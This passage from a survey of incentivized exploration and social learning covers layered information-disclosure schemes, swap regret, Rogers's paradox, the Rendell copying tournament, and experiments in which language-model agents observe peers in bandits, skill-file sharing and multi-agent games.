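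For two arms, Immorlica and colleagues solve this by adding a middle level of agents called group aggregators. They divide the focus groups into separate collections of G_1 groups and assign G_2 aggregators to each collection. Each aggregator sees only the results of its own collection, while all later agents see everything.

If one arm is much better, it looks better in every collection, and all the aggregators take it. If the gap between the arms is well below 1/√G_1, chance determines which arm looks better in each collection. With enough collections, each arm almost certainly looks better in at least one. All the aggregators of a collection take the arm that looks better there, so each arm gets at least G_2 more results, and the aggregators together explore even though each one exploits.

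Ignoring logarithmic factors, the best group sizes make three losses equal. The focus groups lose about G_1. The aggregators take the worse arm only if the gap is at most about 1/√G_1, so they lose about G_2/√G_1. Later agents can confuse the arms only if the gap is below about 1/√G_2, so they lose about T/√G_2. These losses are equal when G_1 is T^(4/7) and G_2 is T^(6/7), which gives regret of order T^(4/7).

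More levels reduce regret further, but if each group drew on a separate set of groups below, the number of focus groups would grow exponentially with the number of levels. Immorlica and colleagues therefore interlace the groups so that enough of them at each level see different results from the level just below, while all of them share the older results. Sharing does little harm because each level is much larger than the one before, so the newest results determine which arm looks better. Each level also has some larger groups whose results skip the next level and go to those above it. These groups provide enough data when the gap is intermediate and the next level's choices are hard to predict.

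| Levels | Regret, up to logarithmic factors | Value for a million agents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| 3 | T^(4/7) | 2,700 |
| 4 | T^(8/15) | 1,600 |
| 5 | T^(16/31) | 1,250 |
| of order log log T | √T | 1,000 |

With different group sizes and still more levels, regret is of order min(1/Δ, √T), up to logarithmic factors, where Δ is the gap between the best two arms. The principal does not need to know Δ. Every agent also sees a substantial part of the earlier results, which may matter to people who dislike having information withheld from them.

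These results describe how regret grows but omit very large constants. With the parameters in the three-level proof, the policy would need more aggregators than there are agents unless the population exceeded 10^24. A platform would have to use far smaller groups than the proof requires. The two-level policy seems more practical.

Agents still have to trust the principal to show them the results it promised, but this is easier to check than whether a platform follows a complicated algorithm. An auditor could compare the records of two agents, one of whom should have seen everything the other saw.

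The policy can still work when families and friends share what they know, if their circles are small and do not overlap. If the first N agents include M suitably isolated groups, the two-level policy has regret of order N + T/√M, up to logarithmic factors. A source that reaches everybody early remains a serious problem.

### Switching communication on and off

Separating people can also help when the same users return in every round. *Human-in-the-loop Learning Through Decentralized Communication Mechanisms* (Hu and Duan, 2025) studies a platform that announces in advance when its users can exchange results. There are far more options than users, and each option has a fixed reward drawn from the same known distribution.

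Myopic users try new options until they know one that is better than the average option. If they can always communicate, one user's discovery ends everybody's search. Suppose there are ten users and rewards are uniform between 0 and 1. After the first round, at least one user has almost certainly found an option above 0.5. Everyone then switches to the best of the ten options, which has a reward of 0.909 on average, and stops searching.

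If the platform delays the exchange by one round, users whose first option gave a reward below 0.5 try another. The best option they can then share gives 0.939 on average. The delay lowers each user's reward by about 0.28 in the second round and raises it by 0.03 in every later round, so it is worthwhile if at least ten rounds follow. Hu and Duan derive the general condition under which a silent period helps and show that, as the number of users grows, a single silent period at the start comes close to the best possible schedule.

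Users who care about their future rewards search more themselves but are less willing to share what they find. A user who announces a good option gives the others a reason to stop looking, and so loses the chance to hear of something better from them. In the equilibrium that Hu and Duan analyse, all users therefore keep their results to themselves until the last opportunity to share. Each searches alone for most of the process, and together they explore too much.

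The platform's best response is to allow communication only once, at a well-chosen time. Users then have nothing to gain by holding back their results. They also search less beforehand because they expect to learn the others' results.

Hu and Duan simulated this using the distribution of Booking.com ratings for 825 hotels in Athens. Over 50 rounds, a single well-timed exchange raised the average user's total reward from 41.8 to more than 46.7. The size of this gain depends on assuming that users who can always communicate share nothing useful until the end. Travellers who post an honest review the day after their stay do not behave this way, so the comparison probably understates the benefit of continuous sharing.

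### Advice for agents whose beliefs are unknown

The scheme of Ramalingam and colleagues, mentioned earlier, does not need a known common prior if agents are unsure enough of their place in the line. The agents' priors may even be wrong. The argument uses a measure called swap regret.

Ordinary regret compares the algorithm's total reward with that of the best single arm. To calculate swap regret, we instead take the rounds in which the algorithm recommended a particular arm and find the largest gain in reward from switching to one other arm in all of those rounds. We do this for each arm and add up the gains.

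For example, suppose three arms pay 0.5, 0.6 and 0 on odd days, and 0, 0 and 0.5 on even days. An algorithm recommends arm 1 on odd days and arm 3 on even days. It averages 0.5 a day, while no single arm averages more than 0.3, so it has no ordinary regret. But arm 2 would have paid 0.1 more than arm 1 on every odd day. Swap regret therefore averages 0.05 a day, and anyone told to take arm 1 would do better with arm 2.

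The BIC condition also concerns an agent who has just heard a particular recommendation. If the agent thinks it is equally likely to be anywhere in the line, its expected gain from switching is an average over all the rounds with that recommendation. This gives

expected gain from disobeying advice to take arm a ≤ (expected swap regret per round) / P(told to take arm a).

In the example, this is 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. When swap regret is low, agents have little to gain by disobeying. Some algorithms guarantee low swap regret for every possible sequence of rewards, so the principal doesn't need to know what agents believe about the arms. Low ordinary regret is enough if agents believe that the arms' average rewards change slowly or not at all.

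An agent who knows its exact place can't rely on an average over the whole line. If it knows only that it is somewhere within a certain interval, the algorithm must have low regret over that interval. Ramalingam and colleagues use an existing algorithm whose regret over every interval is at most of order √(KT log(KT)), where K is the number of arms, so regret per round over an interval of length L is at most of order √(KT log(KT)) / L. For fixed K, this bound shrinks towards zero only if L grows faster than √(T log T).

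Ramalingam and colleagues say their result needs roughly the uncertainty of a customer who knows their place to within 500 either way. This seems too optimistic for a large platform. With a million agents and two arms, √(KT log(KT)) is about 5,400, so the bound is uninformative for an interval of 1,000. If the unstated constant is 1, an interval of 54,000 would bring the bound down to 0.1 per round.

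The principal can instead tune the algorithm to shorter intervals of length L, which reduces regret per round on those intervals to order 1/√L, up to logarithmic factors. But this does not guarantee that average regret over the whole population shrinks to zero.

The method also requires each agent to believe that every arm has a probability of at least α of being the best by at least a fixed margin. Otherwise the principal might hardly ever recommend some arm a, which would make the denominator in the inequality tiny and the bound useless. A low-regret algorithm recommends an arm almost every time it is best by that margin, so the agent expects to hear that recommendation with probability close to α or higher. With a million agents, two arms, α and the margin both equal to 0.1, and swap regret of 0.001 per round, an agent with no idea of its place could gain at most about 0.01 by disobeying.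 An agent who is sure that an arm is inferior will still refuse to try it.

Agents can also believe that rewards drift. The drift has to be small over an interval slightly longer than √T, but over the whole process a good arm may become a bad one.

The resulting guarantee is weaker than the BIC condition. Agents might still gain a little by disobeying, and each must expect everyone else to comply, including those who may arrive later. Uncertainty about position also doesn't help if an agent has already seen the results the principal wanted to hide.

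### Agents who may have seen the results

Chakarov and colleagues add this possibility to the running example. Each agent sees the full record with probability 1/2, independently of the others, and the principal cannot tell which agents have seen it. If the principal could tell, it would use the earlier scheme on the uninformed agents and let the informed ones choose for themselves.

Advice is incentive-compatible here only if every agent who might receive it would follow it. Suppose arm 1 has given a reward of r = 0.6. An informed agent would refuse to try arm 2, which gives only 0.4 on average. The principal can't rule out that the next agent is informed, so it can recommend only arm 1. The same is true whenever r is above 0.4. Nobody then tries arm 2, and agents lose an average of 0.072 a round for ever, as they would under full disclosure.

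Chakarov and colleagues therefore stop requiring advice to suit every agent. They let the principal send any message and assume only that agents avoid dominated arms. An arm is dominated if another arm is at least as good in every situation the agent considers possible and strictly better in at least one. These situations cover any prior the agent cannot rule out and any earlier choices that reasonable agents could have made.

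In the running example, the principal can now recommend arm 2 even though informed agents may refuse. It recommends arm 2 to agent 2 if r is at most a cutoff just below 0.8. From agent 3 onwards, it recommends arm 2 whatever the value of r until somebody tries it, and then always recommends the better arm.

An uninformed agent 2 complies for the same reason as before. An uninformed agent 3 knows that agent 2 may have tried arm 2 or may have seen r and refused. If agent 2 tried arm 2, advice to take it means that the arm paid 1. This possibility gives agent 3 an expected gain of 0.16. But agent 3 may instead be the one testing arm 2, which has an expected loss of 0.14. The gain is larger, so agent 3 complies. Later agents have even more reason to comply, because somebody is more likely to have tested the arm already.

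Once the principal starts recommending a test, it needs two attempts on average if r is above 0.4, and one if r is lower. Total expected regret is about 0.58 however many agents arrive, compared with 0.51 when nobody sees the record. A leak that reaches half of the population raises regret only slightly here, even though it leaves no useful rule that all agents would follow.

Messages other than advice can help when agents are indifferent. Suppose arm 1 always yields 0.5 and arm 2's reward is uniform between 0 and 1. Agent 1 is indifferent and may take either arm, and agent 2 cannot assign a probability to that choice. If agent 1 took arm 2, the principal sends agent 2 that arm's reward. Otherwise, the principal sends a random number between 0.5 and 1. If agent 2 receives 0.8, it knows that arm 2 either yields 0.8 or is untested and yields 0.5 on average. Arm 2 is better than arm 1 in the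 first case and equally good on average in the second, so agent 2 takes it.

Some problems have no solution of this kind. If every agent is certain to see the record, the principal has no information left to withhold, and agents behave as they do under full disclosure.

Exploration can also fail when agents see nothing but are unsure which prior is correct. In another example from Chakarov and colleagues, one of the first two arms pays 0.5 and the other pays 0, but nobody knows which is which. Arm 3 pays 0.25 or 0.55 with equal probability. Since either of the first two arms might pay 0, neither dominates arm 3, and all agents may take arm 3 forever. If it pays 0.25, they earn 0.25 less than the best arm pays each round. The principal can't help because it has no results from the other arms. If agents were willing to follow any undominated advice, the principal could ask one of them to try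 arm 1 and would then know which arm was best.

A little inertia can have the same effect. Suppose agents switch arms only if they expect to gain more than a small amount ε. Arm 1's reward is always 0 or always 1, with equal probability, while arm 2's is slightly below or slightly above 0.5. Until somebody tries arm 1, the arms' expected rewards never differ by more than ε, so agents may always take arm 2 and lose about 0.25 a round on average. Without inertia, the first agent would take arm 1 and reveal its reward.

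These failures are worst cases, because Chakarov and colleagues assume that every agent makes the least helpful choice it reasonably could. In the last two examples, a single agent who tried arm 1 would give the principal all the information it needs, because rewards are fixed and one trial reveals them completely. Chakarov and colleagues leave the case of noisy rewards open.

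## Copying or searching: strategy tournaments and language-model agents

Most of the agents described so far see what others have done without giving anything up. In practice, watching others takes time that could be spent experimenting, so agents have to choose between copying and searching. Anthropologists and biologists have studied this choice since the 1980s to find out why people and other animals copy one another. In their models, strategies that earn more leave more offspring and become more common, so the agents do not have to calculate what is best for them.

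### Why copying may add nothing

Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, used an imaginary species, the snerdwump, to show that a capacity for culture can survive natural selection without benefiting the species.

A simplified version of the model has many possible behaviours, but only one works in the current environment. That behaviour has a payoff of 1 and the rest have a payoff of 0. Searchers always find the working behaviour, but searching reduces their payoff by 0.5, leaving 0.5. Copiers adopt the behaviour of a random member of the previous generation, with no reduction in payoff. In each generation, the environment changes with probability 0.2, and the old behaviour then stops working.

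Let p be the share of copiers, and q the probability that a copier has the behaviour that works. A copier succeeds if the environment has not changed and the individual it copied was right. That individual was either a searcher, who was certainly right, or another copier, who was right with probability q. Therefore

q = 0.8 · [(1 − p) + p·q], which gives q = 0.8(1 − p) / (1 − 0.8p).

| Share of copiers | A copier earns | A searcher earns | Average |
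|---|---|---|---|
| almost none | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.31 |

The first copiers do very well because almost everyone they copy has just searched, so copying spreads. As it spreads, a copied behaviour is more likely to be a copy itself, perhaps many generations old. Copiers stop spreading at 75% of the population, where they earn the same as searchers. Everyone then earns 0.50, the same as before copying appeared. This result became known as Rogers's paradox.

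If the environment changed half as often, copiers would make up 89% of the population, but everyone would still earn 0.50, because a searcher's reward does not depend on what others do and copiers spread until they earn no more than searchers. At the original rate of change, only 62.5% of the population has the behaviour that works, compared with everyone in a population of searchers. The average reward is the same in both populations only because fewer individuals give up some reward to search when others copy.

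A planner could still benefit from copying. If 46% of the population copied, the average would be 0.58. Selection removes this gain because searchers get nothing for the information they produce. The same externality makes long-lived players experiment too little.

Biologists had already described a similar pattern in foraging. In the producer–scrounger game, which Barnard and Sibly applied to captive flocks of house sparrows in 1981, some birds look for food and others join them when they find it. Scrounging works well when few birds do it and badly when many do, so a flock ends up with both types. *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved* (Rendell, Fogarty and Laland, 2009) describes searchers as producers of information and copiers as scroungers. Copying takes nothing from the searcher, though, while a scrounging sparrow eats food that the finder could have had. Additional copiers in the snerdwump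 model harm only one another, by making copied information older.

### Copying selectively

Snerdwumps choose whom to copy at random, do not check whether the copied behaviour works and never improve it. Rogers listed these assumptions as possible reasons why human culture seems more useful than the model implies.

*Critical social learning* (Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda, 2007) changed one of them. Its critical learners copy first and search only if copying proves unsatisfactory. In the example, suppose that everyone does this and can tell whether a behaviour works without losing any payoff. Everyone then ends up with the right behaviour, so copying fails only when the environment has just changed. Each individual searches a fifth of the time, losing 0.5 each time, and averages a payoff of 0.90. A pure copier in this population would average only 0.80, so pure copying cannot spread.

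Critical learning therefore makes copying worthwhile for the whole population. Enquist and colleagues found that critical learning is stable unless copying is very inaccurate, the environment changes very fast or copying lowers fitness much more than searching does.

This solution requires individuals to recognise failure. A snerdwump that falls ill after copying a diet knows that something is wrong, but a diner who copies a friend's choice of restaurant and has a decent meal does not know whether there is a better restaurant nearby. Critical learners would settle for the decent one, so in a bandit problem they could still leave the best arm untried.

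Rendell and colleagues also simulated 6,400 individuals on a grid and found that pure copying can spread when individuals interact mainly with their neighbours, even if it lowers the average reward below that of a population of searchers. Selective copying could prevent this, but under some conditions pure copiers still outcompeted selective copiers.

### A tournament of strategies

These models compare only a few strategies. To test many more, Rendell et al. (2010), in *Why Copy Others?*, held a computer tournament with a first prize of €10,000 and received 104 entries. Agents faced a bandit with 100 arms, a few of which paid far more than the rest. Payoffs changed at random over time. In each round, an agent made one of three moves:

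- Innovate revealed the exact payoff of a random arm that the agent did not know.
- Observe revealed, with some error, an arm that another agent was playing and what it paid.
- Exploit played an arm that the agent already knew. Only this move earned anything.

Agents lived for 50 rounds on average. When one died, another agent's offspring replaced it and usually inherited the parent's strategy. Agents with higher average payoffs were more likely to reproduce. A strategy's score was its average share of the population late in the simulation. Strategies first competed in pairs, and the ten best then competed together.

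Strategies that did more of their learning by observing scored higher, and the top two hardly ever innovated. This happened even though Observe and Innovate each took one round and, in the first stage, 53% of Observe moves taught the agent nothing new, mostly because it already knew the arm. When Rendell et al. changed the winner, *discountmachine*, so that it could learn only by innovating, it came last among the ten finalists.

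Copying worked because agents usually played the best arm they knew. The tournament drew payoffs from an exponential distribution. If a random arm yields an average of 1, the better of two arms yields an average of 1.5 and the best of five about 2.3. An agent who copied therefore benefited from the other agent's comparison of several arms. Copying did poorly in modified simulations where agents did not select arms this way.

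The top two strategies also gave less weight to old information. Suppose an agent learned i rounds ago that an arm paid w. If m is the average payoff of all arms and c is the estimated chance per round that a payoff changes, these strategies expected the arm to pay

w(1 − c)^i + m[1 − (1 − c)^i].

If each arm's payoff is redrawn with probability c = 0.1 per round, and new payoffs average m = 1, an arm that paid 5 has an expected payoff of 3.4 after five rounds and 1.5 after 20. Successful strategies also spent few rounds learning, mostly just after payoffs dropped.

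The strategies that ranked highest in the tournament tended to produce the lowest average payoffs when Rendell et al. ran each finalist in a population that used nothing else. A population that only copies can discover new arms only through copying errors, and without these errors, these populations could not maintain high payoffs. In mixed populations, the top two strategies kept their places even without copying errors, because they could copy arms that other agents had discovered. Pure copying can therefore displace a mixture of copying and search and leave everyone worse off, whereas in the snerdwump model it only removed the gain.

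People may copy less than these strategies did. According to *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West*, several research groups have found that people in laboratory experiments copy less than would maximise their payoffs. In the cascade experiments, too, many subjects relied heavily on their own signals. The evidence that people explore less in groups is mixed, as *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* notes.

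### Language models that can watch one another

Agents built on language models can work out a procedure themselves or download one that other agents use. When the agents have a common goal, the designer can decide what they share. OpenAI, for example, coordinated about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. In *From Solo to Social Learning*, Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026) studied agents that each pursue their own reward and choose whether to copy others.

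Their first experiment adapts the tournament. Ten copies of the same model play a 25-armed bandit for 100 rounds. The arms' average payoffs are fixed, but rewards are noisy. In each round, an agent may choose one peer and see which arm that peer pulled in the previous round and what reward it received. The agent then pulls an arm itself. There is no separate move for innovating, because every pull earns a reward and provides information.

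Observing does not use up a round, but it uses tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes. Each agent can generate 4,096 tokens a round for all its reasoning, and unused tokens expire. An agent that runs out before it has chosen an arm earns nothing. Copying therefore uses more tokens the longer the agent deliberates over it. In the comparison groups, copies of the same model play the same arms but cannot observe one another.

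To check that observing could help, Jha and colleagues first tested simple algorithms. One group of agents used ordinary UCB. The other used a two-step version, which first applies the UCB rule to decide whether to consult a peer, and which one, and adds that peer's latest result to its own data. It then uses UCB to choose an arm. The two-step agents earned 25.7 more in total over the 100 rounds, mostly because they found good arms sooner. By the last round, they were earning 0.11 less per pull than the best arm, compared with 0.25 less for agents using ordinary UCB.

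An algorithm can also benefit from its peers without seeing their rewards. *Exploiting Expertise of Non-Expert and Diverse Agents in Social Bandit Learning* presents an algorithm that learns selectively from others' choices, and its regret grows only logarithmically.

The language models did not benefit in the same way. The table shows how their results changed when they could observe peers, with standard errors where Jha and colleagues report them.

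| Change when agents can observe | Qwen3-14B | Ministral-3-14B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward | +1.5% | +4.0% | −20.7% |
| Reward per token | −30% ± 13 | −42% ± 12 | −52% ± 8 |
| Reward per round at equal token use | +0.14 ± 0.33 | +0.37 ± 0.34 | −1.24 ± 0.45 |

All three models earned less per token, but only the drop for GPT-OSS remains statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. None of the differences at equal token use remains significant after correction. Qwen and Ministral earned about as much as before but appear to have used more tokens. The evidence that observing did harm is therefore strong only for GPT-OSS. The other two models failed to gain from information that a simple algorithm could use.

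### Good copies and narrow search

The agents did not fail because they copied bad arms. In 93% of the cases where Jha and colleagues could make the comparison, the copied arm that a GPT-OSS agent pulled was better than the best arm it had found on its own. This figure overstates the benefit of copying, because an agent that starts copying early has found few arms of its own, and the best of those is easier to beat.

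The groups also searched less widely. GPT-OSS agents who could observe soon settled on a few good arms and left many others untried. Qwen agents who could observe sometimes deliberated until they ran out of tokens, and completed only 81% of their pulls, compared with 98% for agents who could not observe.

Jha and colleagues tried to fix each problem separately, and applied each remedy to both kinds of group. The first reserved half of the tokens for choosing an arm, which raised the completion rate for pulls by about 20 percentage points among Qwen's observing agents. The second blocked observation in a random 15% of cases and made the agent pull an arm it had neither tried nor seen. GPT-OSS groups then used a wider range of arms.

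Both remedies worked as designed, but agents who could observe still did not reliably outperform those who could not. With Ministral, forced search raised the average reward per round by 1.03 for agents on their own but by only 0.33 for those who could observe. One reason may be that the observing agents' share of uncompleted pulls rose by 12 percentage points under forced search. Forced search also helped agents on their own, who had no one to copy, so copying cannot be the only reason Ministral explored too little.

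The experiment does not show that the models were free-riding strategically. They may have found a good arm in a peer's results and stopped looking, as myopic agents would. Hoelzemann and Klein could partly separate these explanations by comparing people who held the same beliefs, but Jha and colleagues did not measure their agents' beliefs.

Agents can also search less without earning less, because a group that quickly agrees on a good arm can do well as long as that arm stays good. In a version with effectively unlimited arms, agents using each of the three models discovered fewer arms independently when they could observe. GPT-OSS agents still earned about 0.82 more per round when they could observe, with a standard error of 0.47. This advantage almost disappeared when payoffs changed every 25 rounds.

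### Agents that write and share skills

An agent can improve a procedure after copying it, whereas a bandit arm stays the same however often agents copy it. The snerdwump model left out this possibility, among others. In their main experiment, Jha and colleagues let agents write, revise and copy skill files, which are instructions that a model reads before performing a task. The task was to answer requests while obeying several constraints that a program could check.

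Groups of five agents started with the same file and learned for 49 rounds. In each round, an agent could revise a skill, test one again, copy the skill a peer had last used, or leave its collection unchanged. It then chose and used a skill. The experiment used two larger models, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5.3-Flash, with six groups in each condition. Accuracy was the share of 200 unseen requests for which the answer met every constraint.

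| | GPT-OSS-120B | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rounds spent copying | 36% | 8% |
| Accuracy gain at equal token use, in percentage points | 0.1 ± 0.4 | 1.0 ± 0.9 |
| Original revisions behind the five final skills, with copying | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| Original revisions behind the five final skills, without copying | 4.8 | 5.0 |

With copying, neither model was clearly more accurate than independent learners that had used the same number of tokens. GLM's accuracy was 1.3 points higher on average over the whole learning process, but the independent learners had nearly caught up by the end. GPT-OSS used about a third fewer tokens for learning but did not become more accurate. Part of this reduction came from the experiment's design, since an agent had to test each new revision on 100 examples but could copy a skill together with its score.

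Agents built on one another's work. At the end, 83% of GPT-OSS skills and 57% of GLM skills had been revised by one agent, copied by another and then revised again. But few independent discoveries survived, as the last two rows of the table show. With copying, all five GPT-OSS agents ended up using descendants of a single early revision.

The timing of copying also mattered. Jha and colleagues gave each agent four chances to copy, either all in the first ten rounds or one in each quarter of the process. GLM groups that spread out their copying finished 2.4 points above those that copied early, and 3.0 points above independent learners. Of the skills copied early, 21% were still the file that everyone had started with, compared with 4% when copying was spread out. Silent periods help the users in Hu and Duan's model for a similar reason. GPT-OSS groups showed the same pattern, but the difference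 was not statistically significant.

Simple rules for when to copy worked well. Jha and colleagues used a program to decide in each round whether an agent would revise its own skills or copy a peer. Compared with revising alone, this cut the tokens used for learning by more than three quarters, while final accuracy stayed within about one point. Choosing the peer by a UCB rule was not clearly better than choosing at random, possibly because copying had spread the best skills so widely that all the peers had similar scores.

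All five agents trained on the same 100 examples, so a peer's skill never contained lessons from tasks the copier had not seen. Agents that did different work might have more to learn from one another. Every group also consisted of copies of one model. Jha and colleagues chose inexpensive models of intermediate ability, and stronger models might be better at deciding when to copy.

### When watching others spreads bad choices

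Agents who watch one another may copy behaviour that harms the group, even when there is nothing left to discover. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) varied how many peers each agent could watch in six games. Ten copies of one model played each game for 20 rounds. An observation link let one agent see another's past actions but never its payoffs, and the number of links ranged from none to all 90 possible. In every condition, agents also received a short anonymous summary of how the group had done. The study comprised 1,080 episodes, 12 for each game in each condition.

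In the discovery game, a safe arm pays 10 and an unknown arm pays 24 minus a cost of 8. In the public-goods game, each agent has 20 tokens of game money and chooses how many to put into a common pool. The pool is multiplied by five and shared equally, so each token contributed returns 5 to the group but only 0.5 to the contributor. The table gives the group's total payoff, with later rounds counting slightly less. In the number-guessing game, the payoff is minus the distance from a target.

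| Game | No links | All links |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 1,823 | 2,031 |
| Guessing numbers that must add up to a target | −8,640 | −5,665 |
| Hunt that succeeds only if everyone joins | 2,082 | 2,408 |
| Public goods | 9,299 | 5,514 |
| Public goods with a minimum total | 3,628 | 2,793 |
| Bar that is pleasant only if not crowded | 192 | 125 |

More observation tended to help in the first two games and harm in the last three, with no reliable trend in the hunt. Payoffs did not change steadily as links were added. In the public-goods game with a minimum total, for example, they fell, recovered and fell again.

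In the discovery game, a group earns at most about 2,053, when everyone uses the unknown arm from the start, and about 1,283 if nobody tries it. Groups with no links achieved about 70% of the possible gain between these two payoffs, and groups with all links about 97%. However, the unknown arm was better in every episode, so copying explorers could only help. The game does not show what would happen if the unknown arm were sometimes worse. It is also a weak test of free-riding, because an agent who tried the unknown arm immediately earned more than one who avoided it.

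Judging from the payoffs, average contributions in the public-goods game fell from about 13 tokens to about 6 when all agents could see one another. Agents copied low contributions. They were not waiting for others to supply information, because they already knew the rules and the returns. The records of individual decisions support this explanation, since in every game except the bar game, agents tended to move towards what the peers they watched had just done.

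Ilami and Heydari also compared four ways to arrange 40 links. The arrangement made little difference in the games where observation helped. In the three games where observation hurt, groups did worst when the links formed two tight clusters joined by a narrow bridge, with payoffs 13% to 33% lower than under the best arrangement. Each cluster may have settled into its own bad habits and seen too little of the other to correct them.

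All of these results come from one small model, qwen2.5:7b, with about seven billion parameters. Ilami and Heydari also adjusted the games in pilot runs so that information could change the outcome, which makes the effect sizes a poor guide to other settings. The rules of the public-goods game did not require agents to copy the lowest contributors, so a model that tended to copy generous peers might contribute more rather than less when it could see them.
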